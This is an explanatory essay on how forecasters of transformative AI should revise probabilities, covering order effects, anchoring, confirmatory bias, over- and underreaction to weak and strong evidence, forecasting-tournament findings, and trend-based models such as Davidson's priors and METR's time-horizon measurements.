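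With decks that were 60% one colour, a participant who had seen two blue cards and one orange should have given the blue deck a 60% chance. Participants reported a chance about nine points lower when the orange card came last than when it came first or second. Whether it came first or second made little difference. After three blue cards and one orange, the gap was about ten points.

Only a quarter to a third of the participants included in these averages were sensitive to order. Their estimates were 25 to 57 points lower when the conflicting card came last, and many of them then favoured the orange deck, although most of the cards were blue. The next blue card largely corrected the error. If forecasters behave similarly, the estimates they publish just after a surprising finding are their least reliable.

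Agranov and Reshidi (2024), in *Disentangling Suboptimal Updating*, also found recency when they gave people two signals of different accuracy, in both easy and difficult problems. People did best on easy problems when they saw both signals at once. On difficult problems, they could do better seeing the signals in sequence, because recency offset their failure to give the more accurate signal enough extra weight. Hoffman, Kagel and Levin (2011) found that the average answer was almost exactly right when people received two signals together. When the signals came one at a time, the average fell on one side of that answer if the good news came first and on the other side if the bad news did.

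Training and experience don't reliably prevent order effects. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) found recency even after training meant to help people understand the task, and the effect was larger when the conflicting items were further apart, as the belief-adjustment model predicts. In *Learning from examples does not prevent order effects in belief revision* (2010), participants classified planes as hostile or commercial and got feedback on each one, but order still mattered. *Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process* (1990) reports the effect in professional auditors. *Tax Professionals Belief Revision*, by Pei, Reckers and Wyndelts, reports that order affected experienced tax professionals but not inexperienced ones, who were instead swayed by what the client wanted.

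Primacy is also common, and researchers disagree about when to expect it. Bond, Carlson and colleagues (2006) describe an older theory that almost reverses Hogarth and Einhorn's, which says that judgements formed as the information arrives tend to show primacy, while judgements made later from memory tend to show recency. *First Impression Bias* (Hirshleifer, Lourie and colleagues, 2021) provides the best evidence of primacy among working forecasters. When a company had done especially well in the year before a stock analyst began covering it, the analyst's later earnings forecasts were too optimistic. A bad year made the forecasts too pessimistic, and this effect was larger and lasted longer.

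A forecaster can't avoid order effects just by giving the evidence to a language model. *Elicitation Matters* (2026) gave the same observations in different orders to a language model and to a standard statistical model. Only the statistical model always reached the same final state.

None of these experiments involved forecasts of transformative AI, so they can't show whether recency or primacy is the bigger problem there. Recency seems the likelier problem for forecasters who publish a number after each release, because they work much like Sarnoff's participants. Forecasters who formed a view years ago and rarely restate it look more like the analysts.

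### When the evidence itself is uncertain

Bayes' rule, as used so far, assumes that the forecaster becomes certain of each finding. Often they don't. A company may announce that its model completed a set of hard research tasks unaided, and the forecaster may suspect that it had help. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for such cases, now called Jeffrey conditionalization. With H for transformative AI by 2035 and E for the model really having completed the tasks,

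new P(H) = P(H | E) × new P(E) + P(H | not E) × new P(not E)

Each report sets a new probability for E and leaves the two conditional probabilities fixed, so the final estimate depends only on the last report. In the running example, the conditional probabilities are 34.0% and 14.6%, and the probability of E starts at 79.5%. Suppose the announcement raises it to 95% and a critical review then lowers it to 60%. The estimate for transformative AI goes from 30% to 33% and then to 26%. If the review comes first and sets the probability of E to 60%, and the announcement then sets it to 95%, the final estimate is 33%.

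In 1978 the philosopher Hartry Field argued that a report should be described by how much it changes a probability, not by the resulting probability. His version is equivalent to multiplying the odds of E by a fixed factor. In the first order, the announcement multiplied the odds by 4.9 (from about 3.9 to 19) and the review multiplied them by 0.079 (from 19 to 1.5). If the review comes first and the factors stay the same, it lowers the probability of E from 79.5% to 23%, and the announcement then raises it to 60%. Both orders leave E at 60% and the estimate for transformative AI at 26%.

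The mathematician Carl Wagner later proved in general that Jeffrey's rule gives the same result in either order if each report changes the odds by the same factors whenever it arrives, even when the reports concern different questions. Under mild conditions, the results match only if those factors stay the same. Wagner also notes that Jeffrey had once made a subtle error by using the ratio of new to old *probabilities* instead of odds. In the example, the review multiplied the probability of "not E" by eight, from 5% to 40%. If the review had come first, the same ratio would have taken "not E" from 20.5% to 164%, which is impossible.

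Lange (2000), in *Is Jeffrey Conditionalization Defective By Virtue of Being Non-Commutative?*, argues that order-dependence doesn't make Jeffrey's rule defective, because swapping the final probabilities doesn't swap the experiences that produced them. A review harsh enough to lower someone's probability from 95% to 60% would take a person who started at 79.5% well below 60%. This seems right, and it explains a mistake that forecasters can easily make. The mistake is to treat a sound final judgement based on both reports, such as "I'm now 60% sure the result is real", as a description of what the review alone contributed.

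In 1980 the philosopher Daniel Garber pointed out that Field's version also has a weakness. If each identical glance at a cloth in dim light multiplies the odds that it is blue by the same factor, looking repeatedly will eventually make the observer certain that it is blue. The later glances add little new information, so their factors should be close to 1.

### Anchoring on an earlier published number

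People who have just considered a number tend to give estimates close to it, even if the number was more or less random. This effect, called anchoring, is better established than its cause. The traditional explanation is that people start from the number and stop adjusting too soon, but Röseler, Incerti and colleagues, in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, found no evidence of the one-way adjustment that this explanation assumes.

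A public forecaster's obvious anchor is their own last estimate, and anchoring on it works against recency. Suppose a forecaster reviews all the evidence each time but moves only halfway from the last published number to the one the evidence supports. Good news with a likelihood ratio of 1.83, followed by bad news that exactly cancels it, would justify going from 30% to 44% and back. The forecaster publishes 37% and then 33.5%. If the bad news comes first, the evidence supports 19% and then 30%, and the forecaster publishes 24.5% and then about 27%. Both final estimates should be 30%, but each is still shifted in the direction of the first finding.

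There is some evidence that people hold on to their earlier judgements. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* cites a study in which students acting as jurors gave a tentative verdict that influenced their final one. In an experiment by Zizzo and co-authors (2021), people who received a series of signals adjusted their beliefs only occasionally, leaving them unchanged in between.

People can anchor on an earlier estimate even when they have little confidence in it. Kang, Agranov and colleagues (2026), in *Do Individuals Treat Their Posterior Beliefs as Sufficient Statistics?*, asked people whether they would rather combine a new signal with their own earlier estimate or look at the old signals again. A Bayesian wouldn't need the old signals, but 68% chose to see them, mostly because they weren't confident in their estimates. This choice wasn't noticeably more common among the people whose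 accuracy improved when they looked again.

How someone reached an estimate may affect how they revise it, even if they accept the estimate. Sarnoff compared each revision in a sequence with the revision the same person made when the experiment supplied the same starting number. A Bayesian would make the same revision in both cases. But after four cards that ended in agreement with the majority, the estimates were about seven points more extreme in the sequence than in the matching one-off problem. With more informative decks, the gap was about 14 points.

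### How an early lean changes later evidence

An early finding can also change how a forecaster reads the next one. *First Impressions Matter* (Rabin and Schrag, 1999) models this as confirmatory bias. A person starts out undecided between two hypotheses, and each signal points to the true one with a probability θ greater than one half. Once the person leans one way, they misread each contrary signal as supportive with probability *q*. They are unaware of the misreading and apply Bayes' rule correctly to the signals as they perceived them.

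Suppose θ is 0.6 and *q* is 0.3. Someone who already leans towards the false hypothesis correctly reads the 40% of signals that support it, and misreads 30% of the other 60% as supporting it too. They therefore see support for the false hypothesis in 58% of signals, which is more than half, so further evidence tends to strengthen the error. The same happens whenever *q* is above 1 − 1/(2θ), which is one sixth in this example.

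In this case the person has a 23% chance of becoming permanently convinced of the false hypothesis. The chance is 9% if the first signal is right and 44% if it is wrong. An unbiased Bayesian with the same signals would eventually find the truth either way.

The model also implies that a finding forecasters recognise as contrary to their lean deserves extra weight. Suppose a person perceives four signals for a hypothesis and then three against it, and thinks it 60% likely. Some of the last three of the four supportive signals may have been misread, while the three contrary ones were certainly read correctly. Someone who knew about the bias would therefore put the probability at about 46%, making the hypothesis more likely false than true.

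Many findings in AI research are ambiguous and easy to misread. When no AI model meets a research group's standard for staff work, one forecaster may focus on the failure and another on how close the models came. The value of *q* for AI forecasters is unknown, though, and the model that uses *q* doesn't cover people who seek out objections to their own view. In a related experiment on financial advice, Agnew, Bateman and colleagues found that almost two thirds of participants made choices consistent with a model in which people with limited memory interpret unclear signals as confirming what they already believe.

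Discarding a hypothesis too early has a similar effect, even if the forecaster reads every finding correctly. Suppose a forecaster gives equal weight to a fast and a slow model of AI progress, and drops any model whose probability falls below 35%. One finding favours the fast model by 2 to 1, and another favours the slow model by 3 to 1. Together they leave the fast model at 40%, so the forecaster should keep both. But if the first finding arrives alone, the slow model falls to 33% and the forecaster drops it. If the second arrives alone, the fast model falls to 25% and the forecaster drops that one instead. *Ambiguity and Partial Bayesian Updating* (2021) shows that dropping hypotheses this way typically produces primacy, where earlier evidence has more influence, and that only updating the full set of starting beliefs is sure to avoid it.

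### When order should matter

Two people who start with the same beliefs and learn exactly the same facts should reach the same final estimate, whatever order they learn them in. Order can still change the size of each revision, because early findings change what later ones mean. A success after a failure deserves a larger revision than a success that comes first, but the failure's likelihood ratio also changes with the order, which compensates for the difference.

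The order in which events *happened*, however, is part of the evidence. If a company's 2025 model failed a test and its 2026 model passed, that suggests progress. The reverse suggests a fluke or a problem with the newer model. Recent results can also deserve more weight because AI systems keep changing, whereas Sarnoff's decks stayed the same. But that extra weight should depend on the date of the result, not on when the forecaster heard about it. For example, METR's 2026 re-measurement of GPT-4 provided new information about an old model.

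The order of evidence is also informative when somebody has chosen it. In Barnett and colleagues' experiment, two contestants took turns showing a judge one of five hidden sticks. One wanted the judge to think the sticks' average length was above five inches, and the other wanted the judge to think it was below. Part of the result was an ordinary recency effect, in which the 723 participants, acting as judges, gave more weight to the second stick even when the two were equally strong evidence and should have cancelled out.

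The participants' response to the first stick was more defensible. Many expected each contestant to show the strongest stick available. When the first contestant showed a stick that was only an inch on the favourable side of five inches, these participants moved against that contestant, to an average of 35 on a scale where 50 was neutral. Participants without that expectation stayed at 50. Similarly, if a company always opens its launch announcements with its most impressive result, a modest result at the top is bad news, while the same result further down means little. A reader who knows this habit should reach the same estimate even when reading the page from the bottom up.

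## How well people judge the size of a revision

A forecaster can count every finding exactly once, ignore the order in which the findings arrived, and still revise the estimate by too much or too little. Psychologists have studied this error since the 1960s, mostly with cards, urns and bags of poker chips, because experimenters can calculate the correct revision in those cases.

For decades, experiments seemed to show that people revise their probabilities in the right direction but not far enough. Psychologists call this conservatism, and in 1968 the psychologist Ward Edwards described people as conservative Bayesians. A 2019 survey of such experiments still found underreaction to be "by far the dominant direction of bias". If that holds for forecasters of transformative AI, they should make larger revisions.

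Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024) noted in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* that when the surveyed experiments gave people a single piece of evidence of the usual symmetric kind, its likelihood ratio was never below 1.5. The typical AI finding is weaker than that, so the experiments had provided little information about how people judge the kind of evidence AI forecasters mostly see.

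### Weak findings and strong ones

Augenblick and colleagues ran the standard card experiment with 500 people, varying the strength of the evidence much more widely than earlier studies had. A computer randomly picked one of two decks, one with more spades and the other with more diamonds, in mirror-image proportions. Participants saw one card and gave the probability that it came from each deck. The card pointed to the right deck 50.5% of the time when the evidence was weakest (a likelihood ratio of 1.02) and 95% of the time when it was strongest (a ratio of about 20).

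Nearly everyone revised their estimates in the right direction, and on average they made larger revisions for stronger cards, but the differences between weak and strong cards were too small. People overreacted to cards that were right less than about 64% of the time (a ratio of 1.8) and underreacted to more accurate ones. They treated the weakest cards as more than twice as strong as they were, and the strongest as about two thirds as strong as they were.

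A simple curve fits the averages well. If S is the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio, ignoring its sign, then

perceived S = 0.88 × S^0.76

A Bayesian would have 1 in place of both numbers. The exponent of 0.76 makes people partly insensitive to strength. This is what the curve implies for a forecaster who starts at 30%:

| True likelihood ratio | Ratio as perceived | Correct new estimate | Typical new estimate |
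|---|---|---|---|
| 1.02 | 1.05 | 30.4% | 30.9% |
| 1.2 | 1.27 | 34.0% | 35.3% |
| 1.8 | 1.8 | 43.5% | 43.5% |
| 4 | 3.1 | 63% | 57% |
| 20 | 7.6 | 90% | 76% |

Participants in this experiment started at 50%. A follow-up with another 500 people, who started at 25%, 33% or 50%, found the same pattern, with the switch at an accuracy of 68%.

I. J. Good had guessed that a ratio of about 5/4 was the weakest evidence people could perceive. The participants reacted to much weaker evidence than that, at least when they could see how many cards of each suit the decks held, but they reacted too strongly.

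Augenblick and colleagues explain the pattern by supposing that people know which way a piece of evidence points but have only a rough idea of its strength. Because they partly distrust that idea, they adjust their estimate of the strength towards that of typical evidence, which is too high for weak findings and too low for strong ones. This explanation fits the finding that the effect was larger among people who answered less consistently, did worse on a test of careful reasoning, or said they were less certain, and that it shrank with practice. A dislike of leaving the probability unchanged can't explain the pattern, because 96% of those who saw an uninformative card answered exactly 50%.

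The explanation applies only if people notice the evidence and know its direction. When they are unsure of the direction, the same model generally predicts that they will revise too little, because they lean towards making no change. The direction of AI news is sometimes unclear. Whether GPT-5 was evidence for or against short timelines depended on what a forecaster had expected, so someone who hadn't worked out which it was might well have ignored it.

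### One finding or twenty

In the table, the error on a weak finding is about a point or less, while underreaction to the strongest finding produces an error of 13 points. Overreaction to weak findings still matters, because they are far more common and errors in the same direction add up.

Suppose a forecaster who puts the probability of transformative AI by 2035 at 30% sees twenty independent findings, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.02 in favour. Together the findings have a ratio of 1.49, which justifies an estimate of 39%. A forecaster who follows the curve after each finding will reach 51%. If the same evidence had come as one finding with a ratio of 1.49, following the curve would have led only to 40%. Splitting the evidence therefore turns a one-point error into a twelve-point one. If half the findings had pointed the other way, the errors would have cancelled and left the estimate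 at 30%, but it would have moved too much along the way.

This is an extrapolation, since nobody in the experiment saw twenty cards in a row from one deck. In the closest test, people saw three cards at once and reacted less than they did to a single card of the same total strength. This suggests that a forecaster who reviews several results together will react less than the single-finding curve implies, which would make the revision more accurate for a batch of weak results and less accurate for a batch of strong ones. But people always saw the three-card problems after the single cards, so practice could account for some of the difference.

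People also seek out too much weak evidence and too little strong evidence. In the 2023 version of the paper, Augenblick and colleagues let participants buy up to three cards before guessing. When a card was right 52.5% or 55% of the time, it cost more than the information was worth, yet most people bought at least one. When a card was right 73% of the time, three were worth buying, but 81% of people bought fewer. Curiosity may explain some of the excess purchases of weak cards, but not why people bought too few strong ones. A forecaster makes a similar choice by reading every reaction to a model launch but not the one careful evaluation that comes out a month later.

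### Basketball games and markets

People might handle familiar evidence better than card problems, which resemble a mathematics exam. So Augenblick and colleagues asked 500 basketball fans how likely a team was to win after it made or missed a shot at various points in a game. A shot late in the game is much stronger evidence about the winner than the same shot early on. The fans knew this but underestimated the difference. They gave first-quarter shots about 1.6 times the weight implied by a calculator based on past games, and fourth-quarter shots less than two thirds of it.

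The fans were even less sensitive to the strength of evidence than the card players, with an exponent of 0.41. They switched from overreacting to underreacting at a likelihood ratio of about 1.2, compared with 1.8 for the card players. The switching point therefore varies between settings, probably with how strong people expect the evidence to be, and nobody has measured it for AI news. People might overreact or underreact to a finding with a ratio of 1.2, the standard case in the running example. In both experiments, people distinguished too little between strong and weak evidence, and this result is the most likely to carry over to AI.

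Markets show the same pattern, even with real money at stake. Augenblick and colleagues used prices from bets on about 260,000 sporting events, and from options on the S&P 500, to infer traders' probabilities. They couldn't calculate the right probabilities, so they compared movement with the fall in uncertainty, since the two should be equal on average. In all five sports, movement was too large early in the game and too small later. In basketball the switch came around the end of the third quarter, about when it did for the fans.

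The options behaved in much the same way. Months before an option expired, each day's news resolved almost none of the uncertainty about the index's final level, but the implied probabilities kept moving back and forth. Movement stayed too high until roughly ten trading days before expiry, when it fell below the reduction in uncertainty. An overall average can hide this pattern, because too much movement early can offset too little later. That may be why Augenblick and Rabin had earlier found movement and uncertainty reduction close to equal in sports betting, once they removed very rapid price changes.

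Market prices measure beliefs imperfectly because they also reflect traders' attitudes to risk. Excess movement can also have other causes, such as people neglecting what they already knew. But the market results agree with two experiments that measured reactions to evidence directly, so overreaction to weak news is the most likely explanation.

In late 2026, most individual findings are weak evidence about whether transformative AI will arrive by 2035, because that date is so far off. A forecaster's likely mistake is to revise that probability too much. The same forecaster may revise the probability of a Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2027 too little, because the same findings are much stronger evidence about that.

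The comparison with a basketball game is imperfect because a game has a known end, and the evidence gets stronger as that end approaches. In AI, very strong evidence about 2035 could arrive at any time, such as proof that a model had made a whole company's staff four times as productive. A forecaster who has learned to dismiss each model launch could dismiss that evidence too.

### Stable and changing conditions

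The right response to a surprising result also depends on how often the underlying process changes. *Detecting Regime Shifts* (Massey and Wu, 2005) reports three experiments on how well people detect a change in the process behind a series of signals. The experiments varied how precise the signals were and how likely the process was to change. People reacted mainly to the signals and too little to the conditions that produced them. They underreacted most often when changes were frequent and signals precise, and overreacted most often when changes were rare and signals noisy. *Learning to detect change* (Li, Massey and Wu, 2013) gives the example of an investor, who should consider both how informative the market indicators are and how often the market has turned in the past.

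Suppose a forecaster is watching for a switch to a faster rate of AI progress. If switches happen in 2% of quarters, a result that is 1.5 times as likely after a switch as without one should raise the probability of a switch from 2% to 3%. If switches happen in 20% of quarters, a result that is nine times as likely after a switch should raise it from 20% to 69%. A forecaster who finds both results equally striking and says 30% each time has overreacted in the first case, with an estimate ten times too high, and underreacted in the second, with an estimate less than half the correct figure.

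It isn't obvious whether people are more likely to overreact or underreact to evidence about AI progress. A single model's score is a noisy signal, as METR's re-measurement of GPT-4 showed. If the underlying trend rarely changes, forecasters will tend to overreact whenever a new model scores above it. But AI is increasingly speeding up AI research, so the trend is more likely to change than it was in 2020. If METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace had doubled is accurate, it could be the sort of evidence people underreact to. Forecasters therefore need to estimate, before a surprising result arrives, how often the rate of progress changes, because afterwards the result tends to dominate their judgment.

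*Decision Making Under Impending Regime Shifts*, a later study of pricing decisions, describes the pattern as relative, with people underreacting more in one kind of environment and overreacting more in the other. This finding shows which way the error tends to shift between environments, but not whether a particular forecaster has revised a probability too much.

Whether people revise too little or too much also depends on the question. In *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating* (Fan, Liang and Peng, 2022), people inferred a hidden state and forecast future outcomes from the same information. They underreacted when inferring and overreacted when forecasting. "How fast is AI progressing?" is a question about a hidden state, and "Will transformative AI arrive by 2035?" is a question about an outcome. After a new result, a forecaster may therefore revise their estimate of the pace of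 progress too little and their forecast for 2035 too much. *Over- and Underreaction to Information* (Ba, Bohren and Imas, 2024) presents a model of limited attention that predicts overreaction when the environment is complex and the signals are noisy, conditions that fit AI forecasting well.

### Small steps in a forecasting tournament

Laboratory participants have little reason to care about card decks. The best evidence on people who try hard to forecast real events comes from the Good Judgment Project, which won a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Volunteers estimated the probability of events such as a leader leaving office by a certain date, and could revise their estimates at any time.

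Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, in *Small steps to accuracy* (2020), studied 515 of these forecasters on 481 questions. The average forecaster revised only about once per question, by 20 percentage points. The tournament's "superforecasters", the top 2% each season, later made about five forecasts per question and moved by 11 points at a time. (By then they were working in teams, so the two groups aren't strictly comparable.)

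The study split the 515 forecasters at the median twice, once by how often they revised their forecasts and once by how large their revisions were. It used half of each person's questions to measure these habits and the other half to measure accuracy. On the Brier score used here, zero is perfect and answering 50% every time scores 0.5. Calibration error is the gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened.

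| Steps | Forecasters | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, frequent | 164 | 0.292 | 0.002 |
| Large, frequent | 93 | 0.374 | 0.014 |
| Small, infrequent | 94 | 0.394 | 0.010 |
| Large, infrequent | 164 | 0.432 | 0.023 |

The forecasters who revised in small, frequent steps were the most accurate. Both habits were very stable, so they seem to be lasting traits of the forecaster. People who often re-entered their existing forecast unchanged did slightly worse, even though doing so took effort. These results don't show that nudging an AI forecast after every release improves it, because the threshold for "frequent" was low. A forecaster qualified with more than 1.6 forecasts per question, so an average of less than one revision after the first estimate could be enough. Among superforecasters, who revised much more, the link between frequency and accuracy was weaker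 and no longer statistically significant.

### Why smaller steps would not have helped

It is tempting to conclude that forecasters should make their revisions smaller. The same study gives two good reasons not to.

Forecasters who made small revisions had more accurate first forecasts, so they had less to correct. Revision size predicted the accuracy of a person's first forecast on a question almost three times as strongly as that of their last, and by the final third of the time a question was open, it no longer predicted accuracy. Forecasters who revised often started out no more accurate than others but finished much more accurate, because they kept taking in new information.

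Atanasov and colleagues also replayed each forecaster's revisions with every step made larger or smaller by the same percentage. In their illustration, a forecaster goes from 25% to 45% and then to 9%. The forecasts would have been 25%, 39% and about 14% with steps 30% smaller, and 25%, 51% and about 4% with steps 30% larger. They then scored the last forecast in each version.

Smaller steps made the scores up to 4% worse, while steps 20% to 30% larger improved them by only 0.3% on average. About 65% of forecasters would have gained from larger steps and only 25% from smaller ones. Even forecasters who already took small steps would have done slightly better with larger ones. On these last forecasts, small-step forecasters scored 0.22 and large-step forecasters 0.29, so the choice of forecaster mattered far more than adjusting step size.

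In an experiment within the tournament, about half the participants, chosen at random, received an hour of training. Their revisions became about 12% smaller and their forecasts more accurate, and a statistical analysis attributed 29% of the gain in accuracy to the smaller revisions. Atanasov explains in Scientific American's *How the Best Forecasters Predict Events Such as Election Outcomes* that the training never told people to make smaller revisions. It taught them to start from how often similar events had happened and to average conflicting evidence instead of picking a favourite. Both habits should improve the estimate, which then needs less revision. The smaller revisions were probably at least partly a by-product of better forecasting, so copying them without these habits would miss most of the benefit.

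### How steps can be too small and movement too large

The replay suggests slight underreaction. Augenblick and Rabin found what looks like the opposite in related data, in which over three thousand people forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events from 2011 to 2014. On average, their estimates moved 20% more than the fall in uncertainty justified. For a question that starts at 30%, the squared changes would add up to 0.25 instead of 0.21. The difference equals one needless swing of about 14 percentage points and back on every question. Forecasters who moved a lot on one question tended to move a lot on others too.

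Atanasov and colleagues also found excess movement in their own sample, nearly all of it among the forecasters who took large steps. So the same people moved too much in total, but would mostly have scored better at the end if they had taken larger steps.

Overconfident first estimates can produce excess movement even when every revision is too small. Suppose a forecaster gives 90% on ten questions, and only seven of the events happen. Before the questions resolve, decisive news arrives on each one. The forecaster raises the seven good estimates to 95% when they should go to 100%, and lowers the three bad ones to 30% when they should go to zero. Total movement through resolution, measured as the sum of squared changes, is 1.385, while a coherent forecaster who started at 90% on ten questions would expect 0.9. Almost all of the movement comes from the three questions on which the forecaster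 was far too sure at first. On those questions, excess movement is a sign of a poor first estimate, and smaller revisions would have made the last forecasts worse.

Uneven reactions to evidence can also produce this pattern. If forecasters overreact to weak news and underreact to strong news, as in the experiments, weak news will add needless movement while the question is open, and the last forecast will still fall short whenever decisive news has arrived. Random error in people's estimates would add more movement. The replay couldn't correct any of these faults because it changed every step by the same percentage, whereas correcting uneven reactions requires making some steps smaller and others larger. The tournament data don't show how much each explanation contributed, but each is a reason to avoid a blanket rule to move more or to move less.

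Algorithms can also revise incoherently. Augenblick and Rabin tested a well-known system that estimated the home team's chance of winning throughout every baseball game from 2006 to 2010. It erred slightly the other way, with uncertainty falling more than the movement in its estimates justified. The experiment in *Elicitation Matters* showed that language models can be incoherent too.

### From three months to nine years

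Half of the tournament's questions lasted 81 days or less. A forecast of transformative AI by 2035 has about nine years to run, so a normal revision to it should be a different size.

An estimate of 30% implies the same expected movement (the sum of squared changes), 0.21, whether the question lasts three months or nine years. If the evidence about 2035 arrives evenly, each of the 36 quarters will account for about 0.006, the movement produced by a single step of between seven and eight points. One 20-point step, the tournament average, equals almost seven quarters of expected movement, and an 11-point step, the superforecasters' average, equals about two. If the evidence is concentrated near the end, as in basketball games, the expected movement per quarter is even smaller now.

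Forecasts for nearer dates can reasonably change in larger steps. When Greenblatt raised his probability that AI research would be fully automated by the end of 2028 from about 15% to 26%, he used only a little more than three months' share of the movement expected by then. The same 11-point change in a forecast for 2035 would need much more explanation. These shares are averages, and a single decisive finding could justify a larger change, but they show why a step size that works for three-month questions is a poor guide for a nine-year one.

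Of the tournament's questions with a clear status quo, 77% ended with no change. When a question asks whether something will happen by a deadline, and it doesn't, a forecaster can gain accuracy just by lowering the estimate as the deadline approaches. On questions where timing mattered and the status quo held, forecasters who revised in small steps were clearly more accurate. On the other questions, the link was about a third as strong and not statistically significant, though only 165 forecasters had answered enough of them to be included. Atanasov and colleagues think their results would hold if a larger share of outcomes were surprising. They may be right, but the evidence is thin, and the arrival of transformative AI would be a very large change from the status quo.

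The paper expresses doubt that its results apply where large shifts are much more common, as in professional sport or clinical trials. AI might be such a field. Gradual improvement on benchmarks looks like the slow accumulation of evidence for which small revisions work well, but a new training method that removes a long-standing weakness looks more like a clinical trial result.

Forecasters in the tournament also had two kinds of help that AI forecasters mostly lack. They saw their scores and rankings throughout each season, and practice reduced errors even within the short card experiment. They could also often start from a record of similar events, such as how often leaders in comparable positions had lost power. There is no such record for transformative AI, so first estimates like Davidson's span a wide range. In the tournament, small revisions usually meant that the first estimate had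 been accurate. But if a forecaster's probability of transformative AI has barely moved in five years, a reader can't tell from the size of the revisions whether the first estimate was excellent or the forecaster wasn't paying attention.

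## Updating on an aggregate trend instead

Forecasters who don't trust their own sense of how much to revise can use a statistical model to calculate it. They choose a quantity that many findings contribute to, such as the length of task AI systems can complete, estimate how fast it is growing, and work out when it will reach the level a milestone seems to require. A new result then changes the forecast only by changing the estimated growth rate. This replaces dozens of small judgements with a few large ones, chiefly which quantity to track and what level the milestone requires.

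### How one data point moves a growth rate

The forecaster starts with an estimate of the growth rate and a measure of how unsure they are about it. When a new measurement arrives,

new estimate = old estimate + weight × (observed growth − old estimate)

weight = prior variance / (prior variance + noise variance)

The term in brackets is the surprise. The prior variance is the squared standard deviation of the forecaster's estimate, and the noise variance is the squared standard deviation of the measurement. If both errors are normally distributed, Bayes' rule gives exactly this result.

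Suppose a forecaster believes that time horizons grow by 3.0 doublings a year, with a standard deviation of 0.5. They then observe 3.6 doublings over a year, on a measure with a typical error of 0.8. The new observation gets a weight of 0.25/(0.25 + 0.64), or 0.28, so the estimate rises by 0.28 × 0.6, to 3.17. A milestone ten doublings away was 40 months off at the old rate and is about 38 months off at the new one. If the extra 0.6 doublings were real progress and not measurement error, only 9.4 remain, which brings the milestone a little over two months closer still.

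A forecaster relying on intuition might see the same strong year and move the date half a year earlier. Covering ten doublings in 34 months requires 3.53 a year, so this forecaster has moved their estimate 88% of the way to the new measurement instead of 28%. An update that large would be right if the measure's typical error were about 0.18 doublings rather than 0.8. The forecaster may have a reason to think the error is that small, but they probably haven't considered how large it is.

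Suppose the forecaster in the running example, who gives transformative AI by 2035 a 30% chance, puts about 4% on each single year around then. By the same arithmetic, moving every date in the forecast two months earlier raises the estimate to 30.7%. Raising it to 34% would take a shift of a year.

If the growth rate is constant, the weight on each new year's result falls as evidence builds up, from 0.28 in the first year to 0.22 in the second and 0.18 in the third. A second year at 2.4 doublings would bring the estimate back to 3.0, and the order of the two years wouldn't matter. A result that matches the trend changes only the forecaster's confidence. When a reader asked the AI Futures Project whether OpenAI's Astra model had influenced its August 2026 forecast, the group said no, because it already expected a more powerful model every few months.

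### Davidson's count of years without AGI

The simplest trend to follow is the number of years that have passed without the milestone. Davidson treated each year of AI research as a trial with a constant but unknown chance *p* of producing AGI. After *n* failed years, the expected value of *p* is

E(p) = 1 / (N + n/v)

Here 1/N is the chance the forecaster would have given the first year, and *v* sets how firmly they hold that first guess. In an example from Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), someone who starts at 1 in 100 and sees a hundred failures should drop to 1 in 200 if *v* is 1, but only to 1 in 110 if *v* is 10.

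Davidson chose 1 in 300 as a central value for the first year, after looking at how long other ambitious technologies had taken, and set *v* to 1. Counting from 1956, when the field began, there had been 64 failures by the end of 2020, so the chance for 2021 was 1/(300 + 64), or 1 in 364. The chance of 16 more failures, up to the end of 2036, is

363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379 = 363/379 = 95.8%

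That leaves about a 4% chance of AGI by 2036. Davidson's overall estimate was higher because he also counted trials by growth in research effort, which gave 8%, and by growth in computing power, which gave 15%.

The first guess affects the estimate far more than the failures do. Laplace's rule of succession, the textbook method for this kind of problem, is the same formula with N equal to 2, and it gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. But it implies that researchers in 1956 should have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving within a year and a 91% chance within ten. Once the first guess is as low as 1 in 300, 64 years of failure barely reduce it. Davidson concluded that the absence of AGI so far is not strong evidence against it arriving soon.

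Rerunning the calendar-year version at the end of 2026 adds six more years without AGI, which lowers the annual chance from 1 in 364 to 1 in 370. With only ten years left, the probability of AGI by 2036 falls from 4.2% to 2.6%. Davidson knew that his framework ignored all evidence of how close AI was to the goal. In 2021 he thought this made its near-term probabilities too high, since the best systems were nowhere near AGI. But during those six years, AI systems went from struggling with short programs to completing software projects that would take people months, so by late 2026 the same omission probably makes the probabilities too low.

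### METR's time-horizon trend

METR measures what AI systems can do by timing skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and having AI systems attempt the same ones. For each system, it fits a curve of success rate against the time people needed, then finds the task length at which the predicted success rate is 50%. It then fits a trend to these lengths for the best systems at each date.

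*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November 20 update, found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year, and that the best public models had horizons of up to 27 hours. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, had already reported that rate, up from about threefold a year before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of the computing budget. METR's November figure shows no slowdown yet.

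Measurements of individual models are noisy. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. If this is the usual 95% interval, its width of 3.7 doublings implies a standard deviation of nearly one doubling. The 0.8 in the worked example is therefore realistic, though perhaps a bit low.

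The growth rate of the time horizon is more dependable than its level. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the trends at 50% and 80% success are very similar, even though the horizons differ. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because that would take many more tasks, all of them very short, and a few faulty ones could distort the estimate.

### The AI Futures model

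The AI Futures Project's model adds an account of why the trend continues. It simulates the growth of "effective compute", which is training compute adjusted for better software, and includes how much AI speeds up AI research. One input is the level of effective compute at which an Automated Coder becomes possible. Nobody can observe that level, so the forecasters infer it from time horizons, coding uplift and revenue.

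Using time horizons requires a guess at how long a task an Automated Coder must be able to do, and the group isn't sure that any finite length would be enough. The leading company's revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch AI's capabilities index, but the revenue method, which builds on this trend, also requires a guess at what revenue would go with an Automated Coder. The group gives most weight to coding uplift, whose target level is less uncertain because an AI that could replace every programmer should make coding far faster.

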